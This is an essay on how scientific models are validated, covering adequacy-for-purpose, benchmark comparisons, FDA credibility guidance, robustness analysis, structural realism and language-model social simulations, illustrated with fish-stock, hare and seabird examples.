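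Tsang's advice to change a criterion that no model can meet is more sensible than it may sound, as his example in *A Broad View of Model Validation* (1989) shows. Hydrologists track underground water with a tracer, a substance they can detect in small amounts. In badly fractured rock, they probably can't predict its concentration at a given point and moment. Tsang suggests predicting the total over a region and a period instead, which he says may be all that a safety assessment for nuclear waste needs.

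Predicting the regional total is easier than predicting the figure at every point, but whether the total is an acceptable criterion depends on who might be harmed. If the question is how much radioactive material will reach a river over a century, the total is the right quantity, and asking for a figure at every point was a mistake. But if a family drinks from one well, a model could get the total right and still badly underestimate their exposure. This is why Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable. People who know the rock can judge whether a model is plausible, but whether it is acceptable also concerns the people who drink the water.

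Tsang's partial answer is to have two or more groups study the same site independently and build their own models from the raw data, because outside reviewers rarely have time to do that. He also wants modellers to publish in the open literature, where scientists from other fields may spot mistakes, and he leaves the final decision on validity to the scientific community. These are good ways to catch errors, and they make it harder for one team to choose a convenient test unobserved, but they don't give the family at the well a say.

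Rykiel's answer is that modellers should state their criteria and let users judge whether they are strict enough. That works only if the modellers set the criteria before they see the results. Once a team knows that its model scored 14, the reader learns very little from a published criterion of 70%. Rykiel wants the specification before validation begins, so it would be consistent to treat any later change to it as the start of a new test, which needs new data.

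### Comparison with simple rivals

Criteria set in advance can still be too weak, as the flat line showed. In *Testing and validating environmental models*, Kirchner, Hooper and colleagues (1996) criticise modellers' vague claims of "acceptable" agreement with data, which give no basis for choosing between models. They ask for explicit benchmarks against which to compare a model's performance, as well as explicit criteria, and they think the best way to judge a model is to compare it with the available alternatives.

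On the seabird island, the flat line, which scored 17, is an obvious benchmark. A detailed model of births, deaths and food supply that scored 16 would pass Rykiel's convention but predict these counts less well than a simple average. Comparing the two also deals with the problem of poor fieldwork, because wide intervals make the test easier for both and so give the detailed model no advantage over the flat line.

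Kirchner and colleagues also want tests so strict that an invalid model is unlikely to pass. They warn that even a false positive rate of 10%, where one invalid model in ten passes, makes a test much less convincing. Suppose a sceptic thinks that only 10 in every 100 models of a certain kind are valid, and suppose that all 10 pass. Of the 90 invalid models, 9 also pass, so a model that passes has a 10 in 19 chance of being valid, or about 53%, and the sceptic has little reason to accept it. With a false positive rate of 1%, the chance would be about 92%. Under the convention of 15 hits in 20, a model that hits 60% of intervals passes about one time in eight, which is slightly worse than the 10% rate.

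Comparing a model with others still requires human judgment, because somebody has to choose the other models, and a team can choose weak ones. The best of several models may also be too poor to use. A fishery manager needs to know whether an estimate is good enough to set a quota, and predicting better than a flat line doesn't show that.

For a decision like this, people can sometimes work out the criterion from the consequences of being wrong. Take the Schaefer stock with a growth rate of 0.4, a maximum of 100,000 tonnes and a quota of 8,000 tonnes. Setting growth equal to the quota and solving for biomass shows that a stock below about 27,600 tonnes will shrink towards zero. If the model estimates the stock at 50,000 tonnes, the quota is safe as long as that estimate is no more than about 22,400 tonnes too high. Anybody can check this margin, and a fishing company can't easily argue for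 a different one.

The calculation assumes that the stock grows as the Schaefer equation describes, so here too a criterion for output depends on beliefs about structure. It also doesn't specify how sure the manager has to be that the error is smaller than that. A one in ten chance of a shrinking stock may be acceptable to a boat owner with a loan to repay but not to a conservation agency.

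## Adequacy for a purpose in a given context of use

The boat owner and the conservation agency could agree on every fact about the fish model and still disagree about whether it is good enough, because the owner can accept a larger chance of error. Parker's definition of an adequate model allows for this. Scientists and philosophers had long said that a model should be "fit for purpose", and Rykiel had asked modellers to specify a purpose, performance criteria and a context. But Parker thought that those who held this view, herself included, had said little about what fitness for purpose means.

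She takes a purpose to be a goal. Sometimes the goal is practical, such as protecting a town from floods, but even then people usually use the model to learn something they need to know. People often state goals too loosely for anyone to test a model against them. Two scientists who both want to explain how a drug acts on the brain may disagree about what counts as an explanation, and they have to settle that before they can evaluate a model.

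### One success and reliable success

Parker defines adequacy for a purpose in two ways. Under the first definition, a model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. In her example, a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, concludes that they did, and is right. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if the scientist would often reach the wrong conclusion when using it in a similar way to explain other changes in the climate.

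The more demanding definition concerns a type of use. A model is adequate in a context of use if people who used it in that context would very probably achieve the purpose. The context consists of the users, their method and their circumstances. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. Its purpose is to predict whether the surge will exceed set danger levels at particular places on the US coast during a 48-hour forecast period. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a particular procedure in their usual circumstances, with no power cuts and a climate like today's. The model is adequate if they would nearly always predict correctly under those conditions, even if nobody ever uses it.

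Parker lets the required probability vary with the importance of the purpose, so the boat owner and the agency could reach different verdicts on the same model.

A model can succeed once by luck. Parker thinks luck is an unlikely explanation for reliable success, unless the context is so narrow that it contains only a few occasions. A reliable model must have features that systematically help its users. The storm-surge model, for example, might work partly because it represents the physical processes behind the surge accurately enough. But the helpful feature can be much cruder, such as the constancy of the flat line that predicted the seabird counts. Parker's definition doesn't disqualify the line, but it requires the context to include "quiet island", so the line's good record doesn't support using it after an oil spill.

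A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but fitness comes in degrees. Parker gives the example of teaching Illinois high school students more about world geography. She ranks the possible results from the smallest acceptable gain in knowledge to the largest gain anyone wants, and a model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher rank. Because adequacy in a type of use requires very probable success, models are ranked by the gain they almost always produce, not by their average gain. A globe that almost always adds at least 8 points to a student's test score is fitter than a map that adds 15 points on average but quite often only 3. Someone planning flood defences would probably want this cautious ranking, but a teacher might prefer the map.

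### Accurate models that fail

Philosophers have mostly asked how a model relates to its target. On Parker's account, an adequate model has to suit the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. She calls these the dimensions of a "problem space", in which the model has to be a solution.

A model can represent its target very well and still be inadequate for a purpose. Parker describes a mathematical model whose equations are highly accurate but so complex that its users can't see the explanation in them. The model is inadequate for explaining anything to those users, though it might serve others. She also describes a computer model that predicts poorly because one of its idealizations amplifies common errors in the estimates of the system's starting state. The same model might predict well if its users estimated the starting state by another method.

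Sometimes a method makes up for a model's faults. Suppose a fish model overstates next year's stock by 10%, and the survey that provides its starting figure understates the present stock by 10%. If the true stock stays at 50,000 tonnes, the survey gives 45,000 and the model forecasts 49,500, which is close. If the manager then paid for a perfect survey, the forecast would worsen to 55,000. Parker accepts such cancelling errors as long as they cancel systematically. Evaluators therefore often can't judge a model's parts one at a time, since another part may compensate for a large error, or users may correct it afterwards, as weather forecasters do with known biases.

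More realism doesn't always help. Climate models have become more complex and more finely detailed as demand has grown for information that can guide policy, but Morrison and Harvard argue that the extra complexity and detail don't guarantee greater adequacy.

### Evidence about the Rhine delta

Parker's longest example is a 2014 study by Haasnoot and colleagues, which looked at the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The region needs flood protection and fresh water, and nobody knows how much its climate will change by 2100. The team built a model to screen and rank possible sequences of water policies for the rest of the century.

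Some of the evidence about such a model comes from how it is built. This can be enough to rule a model out. If a climate model represents the ocean as a slab with no internal movement, we can tell without running it that it can't show how the ocean's movement will change. Haasnoot and colleagues checked that their model included the relevant variables and ran fast enough to compare many policies during a five-year planning programme. They also valued its transparency and adaptability because they wanted to explore the options with the people affected.

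They then tested components of the model. In simulations of past years, they checked whether the water distribution component correctly put key lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins. This criterion is sensible because a planner needs to know when damage will start and may not care about an error of a few centimetres at other times.

A direct test checks the model on a sample of the uses people want it for. To test a model that predicts the output of wind turbines, for example, an evaluator can check whether its predictions are almost always accurate enough for the purpose. The result is stronger evidence if the sample is large and doesn't consist of unusually easy cases. Nobody could test the delta model this way, because it covered several climate scenarios, at most one of which will happen.

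That left indirect tests, which examine how a model performs in other situations. Their value depends on how similar those situations are to the intended one. If a model correctly simulates how a substance spreads over simple terrain, that gives only weak assurance that it will correctly simulate radioactive material escaping from a reactor among hills. Haasnoot and colleagues changed the dikes in their model and checked whether flood damage fell by an amount that experts and stakeholders found plausible. Testing the model's response to a change made sense because the team wanted to compare policies. But the test compared the model with people's expectations, which can be wrong even when everyone in a field shares them, as the budworm researchers had found in their work on forests.

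The team concluded that its model was adequate after answering yes to a series of questions about design and performance. Parker observes that the team didn't explain why those answers were enough, and she offers no rule of her own for combining the evidence. Her definition states exactly what an evaluator is trying to find out, but the evaluator still needs judgement to decide whether a particular model meets it.

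### The right reasons as part of the purpose

Parker allows a purpose to specify how it must be achieved. Someone may want to predict correctly whether an event will occur, and to do so "for roughly the right reasons", meaning that the prediction accounts for the main factors that determine whether the event occurs. A model with the wrong mechanism is inadequate for this purpose even if all its predictions are correct.

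Both models of the shrinking fish stock might be adequate for forecasting next year's biomass. If the purpose is to forecast it for roughly the right reasons, at least one of them is inadequate, because the two teams disagree about the main cause of the decline. So people who insist on realistic structure can make realism part of the purpose and don't need a rival definition of validity. Parker gives the same reply to the objection that her view suits only applied science. Scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation of a system, and she sees no reason why that can't be a purpose too.

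Adding the condition makes testing harder. An evaluator can find out whether a model predicted tomorrow's wind power accurately by waiting a day, but that won't show whether its reasons were right. Checking intermediate quantities can help, though the results need interpreting. If a surge forecast is right because its errors in wind and tide are small, the model should match the observed wind and tide closely, but if it is right because large errors cancel, the match should be poor. As Parker points out, evaluators can't say how close a match to expect until they have a hypothesis about how the model succeeds. They may then be able to tell from the comparison which hypothesis is correct.

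Parker's definition reconciles the two camps where they disagreed only because they had different purposes in mind. But they can still disagree about which purpose is the right one. A fishery manager may ask only for a forecast of biomass but want it to choose a quota, which requires comparing what would happen under quotas that nobody has tried. A critic could say that the manager has stated the wrong purpose. The definition can't resolve that dispute, because it takes the purpose as given.

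Some choices of purpose also depend on values. Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that scientific assessment should be able to include goals traditionally classed as non-epistemic, meaning goals other than knowledge. In the case of the contaminated aquifer, the purpose might be to protect the family at the well.

People who want only good predictions can still disagree, as Hausman did with Friedman, about whether they need to examine a model's assumptions. This is a factual disagreement that no choice of purpose can resolve. Still, it helps to argue about the purpose openly, and people can do that before anyone runs the model.

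### Objections

The philosopher Joel Katzav objected in 2014 that evaluators of climate models often can't find out whether the models are adequate. For example, nobody can yet check whether a model predicts the climate of 2100 to within a stated margin. He proposed asking instead whether a model's results are "real possibilities", which roughly means that scientists have no good reason to think they couldn't happen. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that a model can be adequate for it even if nobody knows whether the model is adequate for precise prediction. More generally, she recommends that when evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they should look for an easier purpose that is also of interest. If they find none, she attributes the problem to the state of knowledge rather than to her view.

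The reply is fair, but a council deciding how high to build a dike may learn that a one-metre rise in sea level is possible and still not know whether to pay for protection against it. It is also a little worrying that Parker can reply so easily. If she can restate any rival standard as another purpose, her view is hard to refute partly because it rules out so little.

Philosophers still disagree about Katzav's proposal. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* concludes that possibilities can't replace probabilities as a general framework for interpreting climate models, though they may sometimes be preferable. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2025) defends the use of possibilities against a challenge by Corey Dethier, but concedes that a poor account of what "possible" means can undermine the case for it.

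Climate scientists have judged models by purpose in practice. Several new models gave unusually high figures for how much the planet warms as greenhouse gases increase. Scientists had reason to take these figures seriously, because the models had sophisticated physics and did well on many measures of performance. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), scientists still gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

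Another objection is that Parker undervalues accurate representation, because practical limits such as running time will matter less as computers improve, and the best models may eventually be the most accurate ones. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes. But she expects some limits to remain, including those of the human mind, and she wants a standard for the science people do now. She also denies that she blames accurate models for other people's failures. If a good model fails because of a bad method, she would call it inadequate only in that context, and the best remedy might be a better method.

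Her analysis suggests a stronger argument for accuracy than the one she responds to. She notes that an accurate representation should match good observations whenever and wherever it is tested, whereas an adequate model may perform well in one context and badly in a slightly different one. Accuracy is therefore especially valuable to people who don't yet know where they will use a model.

Scientists who produce data for others are often in that position. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) extended the view from models to data. They think scientists should judge data, too, by fitness for particular purposes. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) replies that this standard can stop being a good way to evaluate data when one group generates them and another uses them. Her example is microbiome bioinformatics,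 the computer analysis of data on communities of microbes.

It is easy to see how the difficulty could arise. Suppose a laboratory processes samples from people's intestines and publishes a table of the microbes it found, leaving out the rarest to reduce errors. The table may be adequate for comparing the common species in two groups of patients but useless to someone looking for a rare infection. The laboratory can't evaluate the table for a purpose it hasn't heard of, and a later user may not know what it left out. (The publisher of an AI benchmark can face the same problem.)

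Parker could answer that the laboratory should report how accurate its table is in various respects and let users judge later whether it is adequate. She allows evaluators of models to start this way, by assessing accuracy before considering any particular purpose. But the laboratory would then be judging its work by accuracy alone, much as her critics recommend.

### Context of use at the Food and Drug Administration

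The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned similar ideas into a procedure. Companies sometimes submit simulations as evidence about a medical device, such as a simulation of the stresses on an artificial hip. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends how to show that such models are credible. Lenz (2022), commenting on the draft guidance, quotes the agency's complaint that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model in its context of use. The final version covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it excludes standalone AI models and draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

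The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a separate draft, covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its main concepts come from the same engineering standard, and it sets out seven steps. A company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and determines whether the model is adequate for the context.

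The FDA defines context of use as the model's specific role and scope in answering the question. This is narrower than Parker's definition, which includes users and circumstances, but the draft covers those elsewhere. If a person will work with the AI model, the company should test the two together. It should also consider whether the data the model receives in use will differ from its development data.

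Risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the draft's invented examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model alone makes the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In the other example, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether each contains the right amount of Drug B. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch independently. Because that check lowers the model's influence, the risk is medium.

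A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria. Like Parker, the FDA ties the required confidence to the consequences of an error, though it leaves the figures to discussion with the company. If the evidence falls short, the company can improve the model or test it more rigorously, but it can also add other evidence, introduce safeguards or change the context of use. For instance, the makers of Drug A could have a doctor review every decision to send someone home, and the same model might then be adequate because people would be using it differently.

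The device guidance has been final since November 2023. The AI guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". Even a final version would only make recommendations, which companies don't have to follow. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In November, an FDA page (2026) still called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

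The draft doesn't require companies to show that an AI model has the right mechanism, and it acknowledges that people may struggle to understand how such models reach their conclusions. It calls for a description of the model, the reasons for choosing it, and tests on data not used to develop it. But a model can pass such a test for the wrong reasons. The draft warns that models may learn features peculiar to one group of patients that have little to do with anatomy or disease in general. Suppose the Drug A model learns to classify patients from one hospital as safe because that hospital enrolled younger people. It could do well on new patients from the same hospitals, then send an at-risk patient home when an older group enrols. The FDA suggests taking test data from a different trial or health care system, which would expose this mistake only if the new patients differ in age.

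## Why testing a hypothesis demands a realistic structure

A hospital may be content with a model that correctly predicts which patients can go home, whatever features the model relies on. But an ecologist who uses a simulation to find out why a population is shrinking needs more than correct predictions, because the ecologist wants to know the mechanism. As Hartig observes, ecologists who use simulations to test or compare hypotheses therefore assume that their models are structurally realistic.

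Such a test usually compares two versions of a model, one that includes the hypothesised process H and one that leaves it out. The argument then runs:

1. The model with H fits the observations better than the model without it.
2. The rest of the model is close enough to the target system.
3. So the observations support H.

Good output supports only the first premise. If the second is false, the version with H may fit better because H happens to make up for a mistake elsewhere in the model. A mistake elsewhere can also let the version without H fit just as well.

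### Predators or disease

Suppose a population of hares falls by 30% a year, and births balance deaths from old age. An ecologist knows that the hares suffer from a disease and suspects that foxes also contribute to the decline. For simplicity, we assume that each cause removes a fixed share of the hares each year and that the shares can be added.

The model without predation has one adjustable number, the death rate from disease, and it reproduces the decline exactly when that rate is 0.30. The model with predation has two, and it also reproduces the decline exactly when the death rate is 0.20 from disease and 0.10 from foxes. We can't choose between the models by how well they fit the counts, and more years of counts won't help, because both predict 1,000 hares, then 700, then 490, and so on.

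Now suppose veterinarians estimate the disease rate independently, from blood tests and from the survival of infected hares in fenced enclosures, and get 0.10. The modeller can no longer choose 0.30. The model without predation therefore predicts a decline of 0.10 and misses by 0.20, so the test can now count against it.

The measurement shows that something besides this disease removes a fifth of the hares each year, but it doesn't yet show that foxes do. With the correct disease rate, the model that had foxes killing 0.10 is also off by 0.10. The modeller can restore the fit by raising predation to 0.20, but a model with starvation at 0.20 and no foxes would fit equally well. To attribute those losses to foxes, someone has to measure predation too, or rule out the other causes.

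Ordinary modelling practice makes this problem easy to miss. *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?* (Evans, Grimm and colleagues, 2013) describes how modellers represent processes that don't interest them by a fixed parameter, such as a constant background death rate, and model only a few processes in detail. This keeps a model manageable. But if the modeller sets the background rate by calibration, it will reflect deaths from every cause the model leaves out, possibly including the one under investigation.

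### How much has to be realistic?

Nobody can make the whole model realistic. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of an ecological community might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. One could therefore reasonably object that only the parts that interact with H need to be realistic.

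The objection is correct, and it makes the demand for realism easier to meet. The disease rate matters in the hare model because disease and foxes are competing explanations for the same deaths, while the hares' coat colour probably doesn't matter. But a modeller needs to know something about the structure to tell which parts interact with H. For example, suppose half of the hares that foxes catch were about to die of the disease anyway. Then foxes that kill 0.20 of the hares add only 0.10 to the decline, and adding the fox and disease rates together overstates it.

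What counts as realistic also changes with the question. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, gives an example from genetics. Early researchers asked whether weak natural selection could change a population at all, and for that purpose they could safely treat the strength of selection as constant. Later researchers asked whether a changing environment could make a population lose genetic variety, so they needed selection that varied at random. When they then asked whether evolution makes a population fitter, purely random variation became unrealistic too, because a population can keep up with its environment only if conditions persist for a while.

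Levins also points out that extra detail can make a model less realistic. It is reasonable to say that plants need nutrients, but if a modeller replaces "nutrients" with only zinc and magnesium, the model implies that nitrogen and phosphorus matter less, which is badly wrong. Similarly, a hare model that names foxes and one disease as the only causes of decline implies that starvation is not a cause.

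### Results that survive a change of model

Levins's method for dealing with the false assumptions that remain was to build several models of the same problem, which share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all lead to a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

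His example concerns a species' niche, the range of conditions in which it can live. He argued that an uncertain environment favours broad niches, while a varied but predictable one favours specialists. Suppose a specialist insect population doubles in each wet generation but shrinks to a fifth in each dry one, while a generalist holds steady in both. If every insect instead roams over many patches, half wet and half dry, the specialist population multiplies by the average, 1.1, and gains on the generalist. But if whole generations are wet or dry, then after one of each the specialist population is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, of its original size.

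Levins reached this result with a model that had two kinds of environment and again with one that had a continuous range of environments. Both ignored genetics, so he built a third model with explicit rules of inheritance, and its results supported the same conclusion.

Levins contrasted this with a fragile result, that species able to multiply quickly have smaller average populations. The result follows from the logistic equation, which also describes growth in the Schaefer fish model. Levins traced it to a side effect of that equation, that the growth rate r also sets how fast an overcrowded population crashes. Adding outside predators can reverse the result. If predators remove a share p of the population each year, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the carrying capacity. With K at 100,000 and p at 0.1, a population settles at 50,000 if r is 0.2 and at 75,000 if r is 0.4.

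Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, wants modellers of societies to look for changes that break a result. In his example, every agent prefers state A to state B and moves to A when its turn comes, so eventually all of them are in A. This result fails if agents have even a tiny chance of choosing B by mistake. If that chance is 1%, the weaker claim that about 99% of agents will be in A at any time still holds.

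Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models doesn't make a result true if all the models are false. Levins replied that each model consists of a shared core C and a variable part V. If C leads to the result R with every plausible V, then R follows from C, and the modeller needn't know which V is right. Observation is still needed to determine whether C is true.

This reply is sound, but it limits how far robustness can support a hypothesis. If ten different models with foxes all show the hares declining, they establish only that foxes could cause a decline, which was already accepted. Varying the models without foxes would be more useful. If none of them can produce a fall of 0.30 under any plausible assumptions about disease, food and weather, the observed fall is evidence for predation, though its strength depends on how well the modeller chose those assumptions.

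Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness can confirm anything. Weisberg (2006) argues in *Robustness Analysis* that robust theorems have some degree of confirmation. Harris reports in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies* that people still dispute what Levins's phrase means and whether there is any truth in it.

### What a false model can teach

Caswell, who distinguished models built to predict from models built to understand, held that we can still learn from refuted models. The hare example supports this, since the most informative result was the failure of the model without predation. But that failure was informative because the veterinarians had measured the disease rate. If the rate had been a guess, the error of 0.20 might have meant only that the guess was bad.

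A false model is enough when the claim is about what is possible. Levins says one task of modelling is to show that a common-sense expectation is "not necessarily so". For example, the model with disease deaths at 0.30 refutes the claim that hares can't decline by 30% a year without predators. It does so even though the true rate is 0.10, as long as such a disease could exist. But it doesn't show why these particular hares are dying.

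### Simple or complex models?

Evans and colleagues dispute the common assumption among ecologists that simple models give general insights and complex ones merely describe particular places. They argue that most simple ecological models are only demonstrations, which at best show that a process is sufficient to produce some phenomenon and can't help to decide whether it is necessary. For example, a modeller who writes in a term that slows growth with crowding learns nothing about how crowding slows growth, whereas a model that represents the food supply and how animals use it can show how the effect arises.

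They think ecologists cause confusion by comparing demonstrations with data from real places. One of their examples is the mathematician Vito Volterra, who in the 1920s compared his simple predator-prey model with changes among Adriatic fish when the First World War interrupted fishing. *Simple models can lead to generality in ecology* (2013), a blog post written in reply, calls the idea that such general models are untestable "rubbish".

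The blog post has the stronger argument on this point. In Volterra's model, if fishing removes a share f of both kinds of fish each year, the predators level off at (a − f)/b and the prey at (d + f)/c, where a is the growth rate of the prey, d is the death rate of the predators, and b and c describe the effects of predation. Less fishing should therefore mean more predators and fewer prey. The opposite could have happened in the Adriatic, so this was a real test, even though the prediction gives only the direction of change. Evans and colleagues are still right that passing it doesn't show that Volterra's mechanism caused the change.

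Their best evidence comes from rabies control. Since the 1980s, European countries have vaccinated foxes by scattering bait. A simple model published in 1981 implied that 70% of foxes had to be immune, and governments planned for that. But rabies had disappeared from some populations with as few as 50% immune. Eisinger and Thulke built a complex model that represents individual foxes in space. In the simple model, a rabid fox can infect any other fox, however distant, while in the complex model it mostly infects its own group and the neighbouring ones. By the complex model's estimate, 60% immunity is enough, and aiming for that would take about a third less bait and save roughly €15 million a year.

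They then let infection spread across the whole population and made vaccination even across the landscape, and their model gave 70%. The two assumptions about space together therefore explain the disagreement, but this test can't separate their effects. Space probably matters because a rabid fox soon runs out of healthy neighbours. The simple model did err on the safe side, and the complex model doesn't exactly match the field figure of 50% either.

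Evans and colleagues also argue that complex models are more general. For example, in the growth equation dN/dt = aN + bN^(1+α), setting b to zero gives the simpler equation dN/dt = aN, so the complex equation covers every case the simple one does, and more. Orzack, one of the co-authors, had used a similar argument against Levins twenty years earlier. Levins replied that zero is just another number in mathematics but not in biology, where "nonpredation is not just a special kind of predation". A population that follows dN/dt = 0.1N − 0.0001N² levels off at 1,000, but without the last term it grows forever.

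If a modeller sets the predation rate by calibration, the fitted value will almost never be exactly zero, so the model will contain predators whether or not the forest does. To test the hypothesis that there is no predation, the modeller has to treat it as a separate claim and ask whether the data count against it.

Complexity thus helps a test when it adds something ecologists know, such as that rabid foxes mostly infect their neighbours. But each unmeasured parameter it adds can hide an error, as the disease rate did.

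### The philosophers' structural realism

Hartig refers readers to a review by the philosopher James Ladyman for a discussion of structural realism. Philosophers use that name for a thesis about the history of science, which is different from the structural realism that modellers need.

Some theories predict so well that it would seem a miracle if they were simply wrong. Yet scientists have abandoned many successful theories, and today's may go the same way. In 1989 John Worrall proposed a way to accept both points, based on the history of optics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects and how much it lets through. He thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether that filled all space. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations also follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which replaced his. Fresnel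 had correctly described how the quantities are related even though he was wrong about what light is. Worrall concluded that people should believe what the best theories imply about structure, but not what they imply about the nature of things. Ladyman later defended a stronger view, that structure is what the world fundamentally consists of.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman had raised a serious difficulty for Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the world outside their minds. If foxes eat hares and hares eat grass, the bare structure of this food chain is three things, with the first linked to the second and the second to the third. A spoon, a bus and a cloud have the same structure if we pair the spoon with the bus and the bus with the cloud. Given enough objects, we can always define a relation that arranges them in any pattern. Someone who claims only that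 some relation with a certain structure exists therefore says almost nothing, except how many things there are. Structural realists can reply that they mean real relations, such as causes, but then they claim to know more than structure.

Modellers can make a claim about a system's structure testable by naming the real relations they mean. In the simplest models, the number of foxes P changes at the rate cHP − dP, where H is the number of hares, because foxes multiply by eating hares and die at a steady rate. The number of infected hares I changes at the rate βSI − γI, where S is the number of healthy hares, because the infection spreads by contact and infected hares die at a steady rate. The two expressions have the same form, so a modeller who claims only that the real system has this mathematical structure hasn't said whether it involves foxes or disease. The claim becomes testable when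 the modeller adds that one term stands for the hares killed by foxes each year, because researchers can count those hares.

The two kinds of realism also differ here. Worrall could give up the ether because the equations survived, but an ecologist deciding whether to cull foxes has to care what the equations describe. Even if structural realism is true of the best theories in physics, that is no reason to trust a hare model with a calibrated death rate.

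### Societies built from language models

Social scientists face the same problem with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and let a pattern emerge from their interactions. In the best-known example, published by Thomas Schelling in 1971, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. But critics point out that the model leaves out racist institutions and redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain districts, which can also divide a city. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) praises the model because its dynamics shed light on phenomena as different as segregation and the separation of oil from water. By Newman's argument, this breadth is also a reason not to treat the model as an explanation of any particular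 city.

Researchers have recently replaced such simple rules with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They give each simulated person a written description and a memory, and the model produces what that person says and does. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) observe that each new wave of computational methods, including AI, revives the old hope of finding universal laws of social life.

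The published version of the review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, covers 35 of these studies. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective, and 15 relied on it alone. Typically, researchers, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the behaviour looked believable. About half of the studies compared something objectively with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. For example, a team studying how a platform's algorithm affects its users might check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, when it should check who shares what and who responds to whom. One person classified all the studies, so the counts are approximate.

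Most of the studies also relied on a single run, although a language model can give different answers to the same input. Cost is one reason. At prices from June 2025, the review puts a modest run with 100 agents at $5 on a cheap model and $100 on a better one. Varying two settings properly takes about 1,000 runs, or $5,000 on the cheap model and $100,000 on the better one. (The review gives half a million for the better one, which doesn't match its own figures.)

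Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the objective comparisons rarely establish "operational validity". They quote Sargent's definition, which concerns only the accuracy of a model's output, but they also require the model to plausibly capture the underlying social mechanisms. This stricter requirement is closer to what Sargent calls conceptual validity, but it is the right one for studies that aim to explain social behaviour.

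Better language models may make the agents more convincing, but they won't restore the readable rules of older models. Suppose a researcher thinks that rumours spread because people copy their friends. In an older model, an agent might share a rumour with a probability of 0.1, plus 0.2 times the proportion of friends who have shared it. The researcher can delete the second term, run the model again and compare the results. Copying can't be deleted from a language model this way. The researcher can instruct the agents to ignore their friends, but they may not comply, and the instruction may change other behaviour too, so the researcher is no longer comparing the same model with and without copying.

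The training data make this problem worse. Language models are trained on the scientific literature, so when simulated people form echo chambers or follow the crowd, the model may be reproducing published findings, including the hypothesis being tested. Larooij and Törnberg call this a form of data leakage.

Researchers can still experiment on the surroundings, which are ordinary computer code. They can hide the number of likes on a post, for example, and see whether agents stop following the crowd. But the result applies to people only if the agents respond to likes as people do. When Yang and colleagues simulated the discussion site Reddit, early likes and dislikes influenced the agents more than they influence humans. An experiment with those agents would probably exaggerate the effect of hiding likes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural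 diversity among the concerns about such agents, which could also exaggerate the effect. Repeating the experiment with several language models, as Levins might have advised, would help less than it seems to, because the models learn from much the same text and may share the same faults.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these simulations may be most useful early in research, for exploring ideas. Levins would count this as success, since he wrote in 1966 that a model is validated by generating good, testable hypotheses, not by being true. Researchers would then have to test those hypotheses by other means.

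## How far good output is evidence of the right structure

One way to test a model's structure is to disturb the system and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Two models of the same fish stock show why watching a system that stays near its usual state may not be enough, however good the data are.

### Two models of one stock

Model A is the Schaefer model again, now with N for the number of fish, a growth rate of 0.2 and a limit of 1,000 fish. It adds 0.2N(1 − N/1000) fish each year, while Model B adds 200 − 0.2N. B can be read as a population in which 200 young fish drift in each year from spawning grounds elsewhere and one resident in five dies. On that reading, only the fish in A have to breed to replace themselves.

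In both models, the stock stops growing at 1,000 fish. Suppose a hard winter cuts it to 950. Model A predicts 959.5 fish the next year and model B predicts 960, a difference too small to detect with one survey. If a single survey is typically wrong by about 50 fish, a biologist would have to average about 40,000 surveys to detect the half-fish difference clearly.

The models agree so well because B is the straight line tangent to A's curve at 1,000 fish. Their formulas differ by 0.0002(1000 − N)², which is tiny near 1,000 and grows quickly further away.

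| Fish in the stock | Yearly growth in A | Yearly growth in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 950 | 9.5 | 10 |
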